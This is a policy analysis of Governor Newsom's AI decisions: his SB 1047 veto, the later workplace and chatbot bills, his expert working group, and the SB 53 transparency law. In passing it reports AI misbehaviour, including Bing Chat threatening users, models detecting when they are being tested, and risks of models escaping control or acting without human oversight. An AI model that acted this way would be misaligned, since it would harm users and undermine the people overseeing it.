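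Use-based rules would have done more for people whom an automated system might wrongly fire or refuse medical treatment, while SB 1047 would have done more against the catastrophes it was written for, except those caused by small models. California could have had both types of rule, as the European Union's AI Act does. Newsom's preference for use-based rules is therefore a reason to sign such rules, but it is a reason to veto SB 1047 only if the bill's drawbacks were too great or it would have taken the place of something better.

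### Who pays for use-based rules

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, warned that regulating uses might be the more burdensome option, though supporters of the veto often assumed it would be lighter. In Hyperdimensional, he cited a Newsom executive order requiring companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. He feared that officials would find it too easy to keep adding disclosure forms and impact assessments.

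Mowshowitz shared this fear. He argued that SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, while many use-based bills require a business to do or prevent something and make no allowance for having tried. He expected such requirements to keep multiplying and to reach small companies, which SB 1047 had exempted. He quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting its narrow approach.

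SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers at first, while a rule about AI in hiring applies to every employer that uses it, including a restaurant with ten staff. Each employer's duties may be small, but the hiring rule covers far more businesses.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 burdened "even the most basic functions", though the bill set no standards for functions. Mowshowitz points out that this burden can instead come from a law that does regulate by function. A well-drafted law can exempt basic functions, but someone has to decide which functions are basic, and Newsom soon had to judge bills that made this distinction.

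### The record up to 2024

Few of the 18 AI bills that Newsom signed in September 2024 dealt with high-risk uses. The clearest case was SB 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored. It lets health insurers use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or other qualified professional can decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. AB 3030 requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care. Both laws regulate specific uses of AI, but the duties they impose are narrow. In his veto message, Newsom justified that year's AI bills in general terms, saying that "accountability, fairness, and transparency" guided them.

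Newsom has rejected some rules for high-risk uses. In 2023 he vetoed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving heavy trucks. Running such trucks with nobody aboard is a high-risk use on almost any definition. LAist reported that he said the Department of Motor Vehicles and the legislature already had safety measures in place. He vetoed a similar bill on the same weekend as SB 1047. These vetoes show that he was willing to reject a stricter rule for a dangerous use, partly out of concern for California's lead in technology. They do not show that he opposed use-based rules in general, since the department's existing rules are also use-based.

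### The 2025 letter and vetoes

In April 2025 Newsom wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency, urging it to narrow its draft rules for automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. His veto message had seemed to favor similar regulation. In the letter he warned of unintended consequences and of costs that might threaten the state's position in technology. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had made similar complaints, while labor and privacy groups wanted strong rules. The agency cut the draft back the following month.

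That October, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, and would have required notices to workers. Unions supported it, and business groups, again including the Chamber, opposed it.

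Newsom objected to SB 7, a use-based bill, for nearly the same reason he had given against SB 1047 a year earlier. He said SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive, a trade publication. In his SB 1047 letter, his complaint had been about "even the most basic functions".

A sympathetic interpretation is that both times Newsom wanted a law that separates dangerous uses from trivial ones. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips read his SB 7 message this way, contrasting AI-driven discipline with scheduling software. On that view, SB 7 regulated uses but did not draw that distinction well. This would explain his objection to the notices, but it explains less well why he rejected a bill whose central rule, against letting software alone fire people, addressed one of the dangerous uses.

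Newsom also wrote that SB 7 "fails to directly address incidents of misuse". A state can regulate uses of AI by requiring precautions before anyone is hurt or by punishing misuse, and here he seems to lean toward punishment. That is in tension with his 2024 letter, in which he called for "proactive guardrails" and refused to wait for a catastrophe, though he could reasonably want more precaution against mass casualties than against unfair dismissals.

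His other reason was that the privacy agency's coming rules already "partially covered" some of these uses. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he did not explain how much they covered. His claim had some basis, since California had finalized two sets of AI regulations that year, according to the National Law Review. But in April he had pressed the agency to narrow the same rules that he cited in October as a reason a stronger law was less necessary.

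On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and the technology industry opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom called the chatbot interactions that prompted the bill "abhorrent" but feared that such broad restrictions might lead to a "total ban" on minors using these tools. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and judge what it produces.

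This objection was stronger than the one to SB 7. A chatbot built on a general model can produce a huge range of replies, and users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. A company could seldom be sure that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a bad reply, so the safest response would have been to bar minors from using it. Although the bill regulated a use, its test was what the system could do. It therefore had the same problem as model-based rules, because it is hard to guarantee in advance how a general model will behave.

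Newsom signed a narrower chatbot bill instead, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires chatbot companies to have procedures for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to report those procedures to the state's health department. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep sexually explicit material from them. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* reports that the veto and the signing followed weeks of lobbying.

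He also promised to help develop another children's chatbot bill the following year. This commitment was more definite than any in his SB 1047 letter because he gave a subject and a date.

That day Newsom also signed AB 853, on identifying AI-generated content, and AB 1043, on age checks for phones and computers. In his message on each bill, he passed on objections from affected companies and asked the legislature to deal with them in 2026, before the law took effect. He could have done the same with SB 7 by signing it and asking for narrower notices. His veto suggests that he objected to more than the notices, or that he gave employers' objections more weight than the unions' demands.

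### The 2026 laws

Newsom's record changed in September 2026, when he signed successors to both of the use-based bills he had vetoed in 2025. On 10 September he signed 13 bills to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). On 30 September he signed several workplace bills, including SB 947, McNerney's new version of the No Robo Bosses Act.

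| Subject | Vetoed in 2025 | Newsom's main objection | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline and firing by AI | SB 7: no sole reliance on AI; notices covering many workplace tools | Notices too broad; existing rules partly cover the subject | SB 947: no sole reliance on AI; human review; disclosure when AI is used to discipline or fire someone |
| Children's chatbots | AB 1064: no companion chatbots for minors unless not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Might amount to a total ban | SB 1119: time limits, safety plans, alerts to parents, possible liability |

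The workplace bill, SB 947, kept the ban on letting software alone fire people. If an automated system was the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask to see the data behind it, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Employers must notify workers when they have used AI to discipline or fire them, but not about every harmless scheduling tool. McNerney had largely met Newsom's stated objection to the notices, and Newsom then signed the bill, as one would expect if the objection had been genuine.

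SB 1119 also fits his stated objection. Newsom promised such a bill in his 2025 veto message and kept that promise. It lets minors use chatbots but limits how long they can use them, and it requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT.

But the lobbying had also changed. After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media's founder filed a ballot initiative to restore its protections, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. The two sides then agreed on a compromise initiative, which they put on hold to negotiate with the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition behind that effort and publicly supported SB 1119. So Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a children's chatbot bill that the industry opposed, and signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. He may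 have been following the industry's wishes, or the industry may have compromised because voters might otherwise have imposed something stricter.

AB 1709, another of the child-safety laws, is harder to explain by caution or by his earlier reasoning. It requires social media companies to drop "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16, or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto because it thought the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a full ban for that age group. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar fear. This time he told reporters that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". He could consistently think that teenagers need AI more than infinite scroll, but by 2026 the risk of a ban was clearly no longer enough to stop him from signing.

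Unions asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support for any presidential run (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which had passed the Senate 28–10 and the Assembly 53–14, according to a California State Senate press release. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said Newsom was "catching up" with public opinion.

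Newsom's explanation was that AI should not come "at the expense of workers and families". He also said California had to do "a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", as quoted in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law in 2025 either, when he vetoed SB 7, so the lack of federal leadership cannot be the whole reason for the change. However, 2026 was his last chance to sign bills before leaving office in January.

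The new children's laws also blur the distinction Newsom relied on in 2024. One requires chatbot companies to assess risks before they release a product. SB 1047 would have required developers to make a similar assessment of catastrophic harms before releasing a covered model. Without tests before deployment, a chatbot could be available to millions of children before the company discovers what it might tell them, so even a rule about one kind of use requires such tests.

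### What pattern fits his decisions

If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because he preferred use-based rules, he would probably have pushed for such rules afterward. In the year after the veto, he mostly did the opposite. He asked the privacy agency to narrow the broadest set of use-based rules and vetoed the best-known workplace bill. SB 243 and the health care laws show that he would accept light rules. He may still prefer use-based rules in general, but if he dislikes every ambitious example that reaches him, that preference does little to explain his decisions.

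General caution about burdens on business explains Newsom's decisions up to October 2025 much better than a preference for regulating uses over models. It accounts for the truck vetoes, the letter to the agency, both vetoes that October and his requests to soften bills he had signed. It also explains why he signed SB 53, a light law for frontier developers, two weeks before he vetoed SB 7. If he had cared mainly about regulating uses rather than models, he should have vetoed SB 53 and signed SB 7.

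Industry pressure would also explain most of these decisions, because companies usually complain about the bills that cost them most. It fits the children's chatbot bills especially well. It also fits the driverless-truck and workplace vetoes, though the businesses affected were not always the AI companies that had fought SB 1047. This part of the record therefore doesn't show whether Newsom was worried about costs himself or was responding to the businesses that would bear them.

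In 2026 Newsom accepted much of what he had resisted, including a social media law that critics called a ban, and caution alone does not explain the change. Narrower drafting explains part of it, most clearly for SB 947. The unions' demands and his expected presidential campaign probably explain some of the rest, since the unions themselves had linked the two. But public alarm about AI was growing in the same months, and he may have become more worried too.

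## Was the bill short of evidence, and what did Newsom's experts conclude?

Newsom's complaint about evidence would apply to a rule on high-risk uses as much as to SB 1047. Whether the bill had enough evidence behind it depends on what he meant by an "empirical trajectory analysis", a term he did not define in his letter.

### What an "empirical trajectory analysis" could be

The easiest kind of evidence to supply is a projection from past growth, and legislators could have had one in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by Newsom's own experts, later cited an estimate that the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so at that rate a developer would have reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 in a little over a year. Such a projection suggests when the bill would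 start to apply, but it doesn't show whether a model of that size could help someone build a weapon.

A forecast of dangerous abilities would have been more useful, but researchers did not agree on one. Newsom's experts wrote in June 2025 that specialists still disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for each view. If Newsom wanted an agreed forecast, no bill could have met his demand in 2024, and the bill he signed a year later could not have met it either.

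Newsom might instead have wanted tests of the models themselves. Researchers could only test earlier models and extrapolate, because Wiener wrote the bill for models that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill would have required developers to test each new model before releasing it.

Newsom wrote in his veto letter that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, so he must have been willing to accept evidence other than proof of harm that had already happened. Requiring such proof would be the strictest standard, and his letter does not go that far. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come close to attributing that standard to him, saying he faulted the bill for addressing future risks that nobody had observed.

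### What people knew in September 2024

Critics of the bill had a fair point that there was little evidence of observed harm. Lofgren and seven other members of Congress told Newsom that August that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They also wrote that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call). Academic researchers from several California universities called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce. Param Vir Singh, a business professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that regulators had some understanding of the possible harms in finance and nuclear safety.

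Supporters relied heavily on expert judgment. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI". Bengio also called the bill "technically sound" in Fortune (2024). Concern among leading researchers is a reason to take a danger seriously, but it does not measure the danger.

Even researchers who wanted more evidence expected the danger to grow. Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that current models might not have devastating consequences but that much riskier ones were likely "in the near future". They also wrote that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. The order's general threshold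 was 10^26 operations, the same as SB 1047's.

The evidence in 2024 therefore supported worrying more strongly than it supported any particular remedy. Nobody had shown that yearly audits would catch dangerous models, or that 10^26 operations was the right threshold for regulation. Newsom's objection is strongest as a criticism of the remedy, and his letter specifically called the "solution" uninformed.

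### Whether to wait for evidence

Bommasani and colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. A law based on a misunderstanding of the risks may do more harm than good. It can also be hard to undo, because companies organize their work around it and officials get used to enforcing it.

Waiting for more evidence is also risky. Newsom's experts quote an international scientific review, led by Bengio, that calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if AI abilities jump suddenly, a government that waited may be too late to prevent harm.

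Casper and colleagues add that waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and those flights made engineers more willing to dismiss safety warnings.

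Their answer depends on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how a developer goes about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

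They list fifteen measures of the second kind, and at least eight have close counterparts in SB 1047: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, shutdown procedures, redacted public documents, whistleblower protections, incident reports, and courts comparing one company's safety documents with another's. The bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was substantive, so on this argument Newsom's objection had some force against the ban but almost none against most of the rest. He had to accept or reject the bill whole, because a California governor can strike out only individual spending items.

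The argument works best for rules that place little burden on developers. Requiring them to register large models with the government means some extra paperwork, a downside Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible." A yearly outside audit costs more, and a legislator could reasonably want some evidence that it works.

They also point out that five of the seventeen authors of the September 2024 statement, including Li, had ties to AI companies that the statement did not disclose. They compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's old tactic of exaggerating scientific doubt. The ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't refute it. Its authors also called for more transparency from developers.

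By July 2025 Bommasani, Li and many of their co-authors, now joined by Cuéllar and Chayes, had moved closer to Casper's position. They acknowledged that the tobacco and oil industries had exploited scientific uncertainty, and they wanted policy to produce evidence faster through testing before release, public disclosure and protection for outside researchers. The main remaining disagreement was how far a state should go beyond such measures while the evidence is incomplete.

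### Who the experts were

The Office of the Governor of California said the group led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes would focus on frontier models. Newsom had just criticized SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, yet he asked his experts to focus on much the same models.

Li took the clearest public position on the bill. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, called its threshold "arbitrary" and complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes. She also wrote that AI legislation was critical and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. Cuéllar and Chayes do not seem to have taken a public position. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which Cuéllar heads, published an account of the dispute that included both Wiener's case and his critics'. On the day of the veto, Cuéllar spoke of "real risks" and Chayes stressed the importance of a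 strong innovation economy.

The final report names 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment, the leaders' institutions. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the September 2024 statement, was one of the report's two lead writers, and three of his co-authors on that statement were senior advisers. Another senior adviser, the Berkeley computer scientist Joseph Gonzalez, was the second of 228 people to sign an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it was not "grounded in evidence".

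So the group leaned toward the bill's critics, but its leaders also sought opinions from supporters. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both written to Newsom in support of the bill, as well as Ion Stoica, the first signer of the letter against it.

### How they worked and what they found

In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the leaders promised a draft by March 2025 and a final report by summer. Newsom's office released the draft and called for comments on 18 March in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), and the final version came out on 17 June. More than 60 people and organizations commented, and companies, academics and nonprofits each submitted at least a quarter of the responses.

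The experts reviewed existing research and added case studies of earlier technologies, but did little new measurement. They argued that evidence includes more than harm already seen. For example, they wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. In one case study, researchers warned about computer security in the 1970s, but the internet's designers left the weaknesses in place. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. In another case study, oil company scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while their employers stressed uncertainty in public.

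In each of the experts' long case studies, the people who warned of danger turned out to be right. The experts did not give similar attention to a case in which a government regulated early against a danger that never came, so their choice of cases may make early action look safer than it is.

Their review of recent evidence is more persuasive. They wrote that, between the draft and the final report, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and might escape human control. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make the tests less reliable. Much of this evidence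 came from the companies' own publications, so California still depended on what developers chose to disclose.

The experts mainly recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They reasoned that developers know their models best, so the state should make them publish more and let outsiders check what they publish. They cited an index that scored 14 large developers on openness. The average scores were 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how developers reduce those risks, and 15 percent for a model's effects once people use it.

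In *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), the law firm Covington & Burling named outside audits, shutdown capabilities, safety protocols and incident reports as the main parts of SB 1047. Newsom's experts supported some version of each except the shutdown capability.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Developers publish a redacted protocol | Developers tell the public about safety practices, security and tests |
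| Independent verification | Yearly audit by an outside firm that the developer hires | Assessment by outsiders without commercial ties; legal protection for researchers who test models |
| Whistleblowers | Covers contractors and reports of unreasonable risk | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law |
| Incident reports | Developers tell the Attorney General within 72 hours | Developers must report a narrow set of harms at first; users may report too |
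| Shutdown capability | Required | No recommendation |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No recommendation |

The experts asked for more independent outside checks than the bill guaranteed. They preferred evaluators with no contract with the developer, while SB 1047's auditors would have worked for the companies they audited. The experts also wanted to protect researchers who test models without being hired to do so, because many companies threaten them with bans or legal action in their terms of service.

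### What they said about thresholds

The experts called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A law with different duties for different developers has to specify which duties apply to whom, and the experts compared four ways of setting thresholds.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | The experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models |
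| The cost of training | Compute or dollars | Compute is the most attractive measure of this kind, but lawmakers should not use it alone |
| The model's abilities | Score on a hacking test | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not know who uses their models |

Newsom's experts advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. A legislature can exempt small firms if it wants to protect start-ups, but it should look at what a model can do if it wants to prevent misuse. It also has to consider when and how easily the chosen quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute can be measured before a model is released, while user numbers are known only afterward.

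Newsom had asked whether the law should be based on compute and cost or on "the system's actual risks". The experts partly agreed. They wrote that compute has "limited predictive power" as a measure of risk because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model, and they strengthened this criticism after the March draft. But they still thought compute could work as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely, which is close to how SB 1047 used it.

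The bill did not fully meet the experts' standard, however. It combined compute with dollars, but they count both as measures of cost, so combining them does little to fix the weakness they describe. (They also mention only the $100 million figure when they summarize the bill.) They wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as update its value, but SB 1047 let a state agency change the number of operations and not switch to another measure, such as test results. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more freedom, since they can also consider a model's test results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

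### Which objections the report supports

The experts agreed with Newsom that compute and cost alone are poor guides to danger and that a law must be able to adapt. They also partly supported his warning about smaller models. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling. But they were writing about small developers and cheaper general-purpose models, and did not examine whether small, specialized models were as dangerous as large ones.

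The experts hardly tested Newsom's objection about high-risk uses. Some commenters on the draft asked for rules on particular uses of AI, and the experts listed this among the topics outside their scope. They did suggest that a threshold might depend partly on whether people use a model for decisions about jobs or housing.

Newsom's objection about evidence is his weakest. The experts accepted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and they favored more transparency even where "causal links to potential outcomes" remained uncertain. By that standard, a legislature in 2024 had enough reason to require disclosure, whistleblower protections and incident reports. It is less clear that it had enough reason to forbid releases or require a shutdown capability, because the experts recommended neither. They also declined to argue for or against any particular bill, including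 SB 1047.

### A request for knowledge or a way to delay

Critics had reason to suspect that Newsom wanted the delay more than the advice. He could have asked for the advice much earlier, since he had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced the bill. He chose a leader for the expert group who had publicly opposed SB 1047. He set no deadline and did not promise to follow the group's recommendations. Most of the group's report reviews published work, and legislators could have received a similar review while they were still amending the bill.

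The group's work suggests a real inquiry. It finished within nine months, published a draft for public criticism, and endorsed much of what its leaders' allies had opposed. This is better evidence that the experts were independent than that Newsom was sincere, because he could have hoped for a different answer. But if he only wanted to delay, he took a risk by letting academics report publicly mid-session, when lawmakers could still act on their advice.

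Newsom publicly welcomed the final report but did not commit to any of its recommendations. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), his office quoted him thanking the experts and contrasting California with President Trump, who was backing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Newsom's request for the report may have been both sincere and a convenient way to delay. Either way, it made the same objection much harder to raise again. When legislators considered SB 53 that year, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's review of the bill quoted Newsom's demand for a trajectory analysis, then described the group's research and its June report.

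## Why did Newsom sign SB 53 a year later?

Newsom now had the study he had asked for, and Wiener drew on it to write another bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although Newsom had objected to choosing models by compute. But SB 53 requires much less of developers. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, or he may have minded a crude threshold less because the requirements were lighter.

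### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

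Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, protect certain whistleblowers, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the law's fines for ignoring these duties apply only to large developers.

Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

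SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

SB 53 holds companies to the commitments in their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard for what a framework must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework with a justification.

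| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Kept, without the cost test |
| Published safety document | Redacted protocol; Attorney General could see the full text | Redacted framework; no state right to see the full text | Weakened |
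| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Neither | Dropped |
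| Main penalty | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updating the threshold | Binding state regulations | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | Weakened |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded | Kept |

SB 53 also dropped most of the duties SB 1047 imposed before training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, and many were already publishing similar documents.

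SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few ways. It has no cost test, so it covers general-purpose models above the compute threshold no matter how little they cost to train. The state can also fine a large company for failing to publish a required document or report an incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 1047's main fine applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

But the fines are small for companies of this size. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million to train. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that just meets the revenue test. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that this amounts to $20,000 per life for an incident that kills 50 people. That comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the fines are for breaking the law's disclosure rules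 or the company's own framework. A company that followed both would owe nothing under SB 53 for the deaths.

### How the bill became lighter

The bill was considerably stronger in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer every year, protected contractors as well as employees, and required companies to report any theft of a model's weights.

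The committee then added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It required companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. It also added a revenue threshold, initially $100 million, to exempt start-ups.

Most of these additions did not last. At the end of August, legislators removed the audits and raised the revenue test to $500 million. By 5 September they had also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would now have to report stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury. One change made the bill stricter, lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic incident from more than 100 to more than 50.

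Another of these amendments relates directly to Newsom's complaint about smaller models. Under the July version, once a developer had trained one model above the compute threshold, it also had to publish safety information about its smaller general-purpose models or explain why it had left them out. The final law applies these duties only to models above the threshold. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, the July version would have covered a model like it, but the law Newsom signed does not. The whistleblower section still covers dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

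Newsom's office took part in the negotiations over SB 53. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes to the bill came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024, by Wiener's account, the governor's office did not engage with him at all.

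Newsom therefore had the chance to ask for better coverage of smaller models, but the bill ended up covering fewer of them. Nobody has disclosed what his office requested. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and when the San Francisco Public Press asked his staff who had made the edits, they said they were "unable to answer these questions".

The Assembly passed the final bill 57–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day. New York could still get a stronger law. Its legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which at that point still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed fines of up to $30 million.

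### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. Anthropic (2025) said that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that it would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did. The company thought a legal requirement would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by reducing safety and disclosure. It called the compute threshold an "acceptable starting point" but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. Anthropic, the bill's main supporter in the industry, also wanted companies to publish more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules themselves, but the final law was weaker on these points than it wanted.

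OpenAI tried to limit what California could require. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that the state should treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, also asked for exemptions for smaller developers and argued that federal agencies could run national security tests that a state could not. Miles Brundage, quoted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, called OpenAI's sudden interest in harmonizing rules "very disingenuous" and suspected it mainly wanted fewer bills.

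OpenAI got only a small part of this. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but only in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Signing the European code does not exempt a company from any part of SB 53.

Meta called the law a "positive step" on the day Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A month earlier, Meta had launched a political committee to fight AI regulation in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another such committee. Google took no public position, but Gizmodo reported that trade groups whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta opposed the bill.

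Transformer found that opponents were quieter than in 2024 and made their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight organizations against the bill on 9 September, compared with more than 150 opponents of SB 1047. None of the eight was an AI developer. Supporters included labor unions, the University of California and the state Democratic Party.

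The trade groups' main argument closely resembled Newsom's from 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly wrote that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek and Newsom's experts as evidence that small companies can build dangerous models. Their letter appears in the Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and complained that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

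Newsom signed the bill without either change, although the legislature had again heard the argument about small models, with support from his own experts.

### What Newsom said about signing

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, says the expert report provides "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He writes that SB 53 builds on that report and balances innovation with public safety. He also stresses that Congress has not set national standards, and asks California's legislature to align the law with any standards Congress later adopts.

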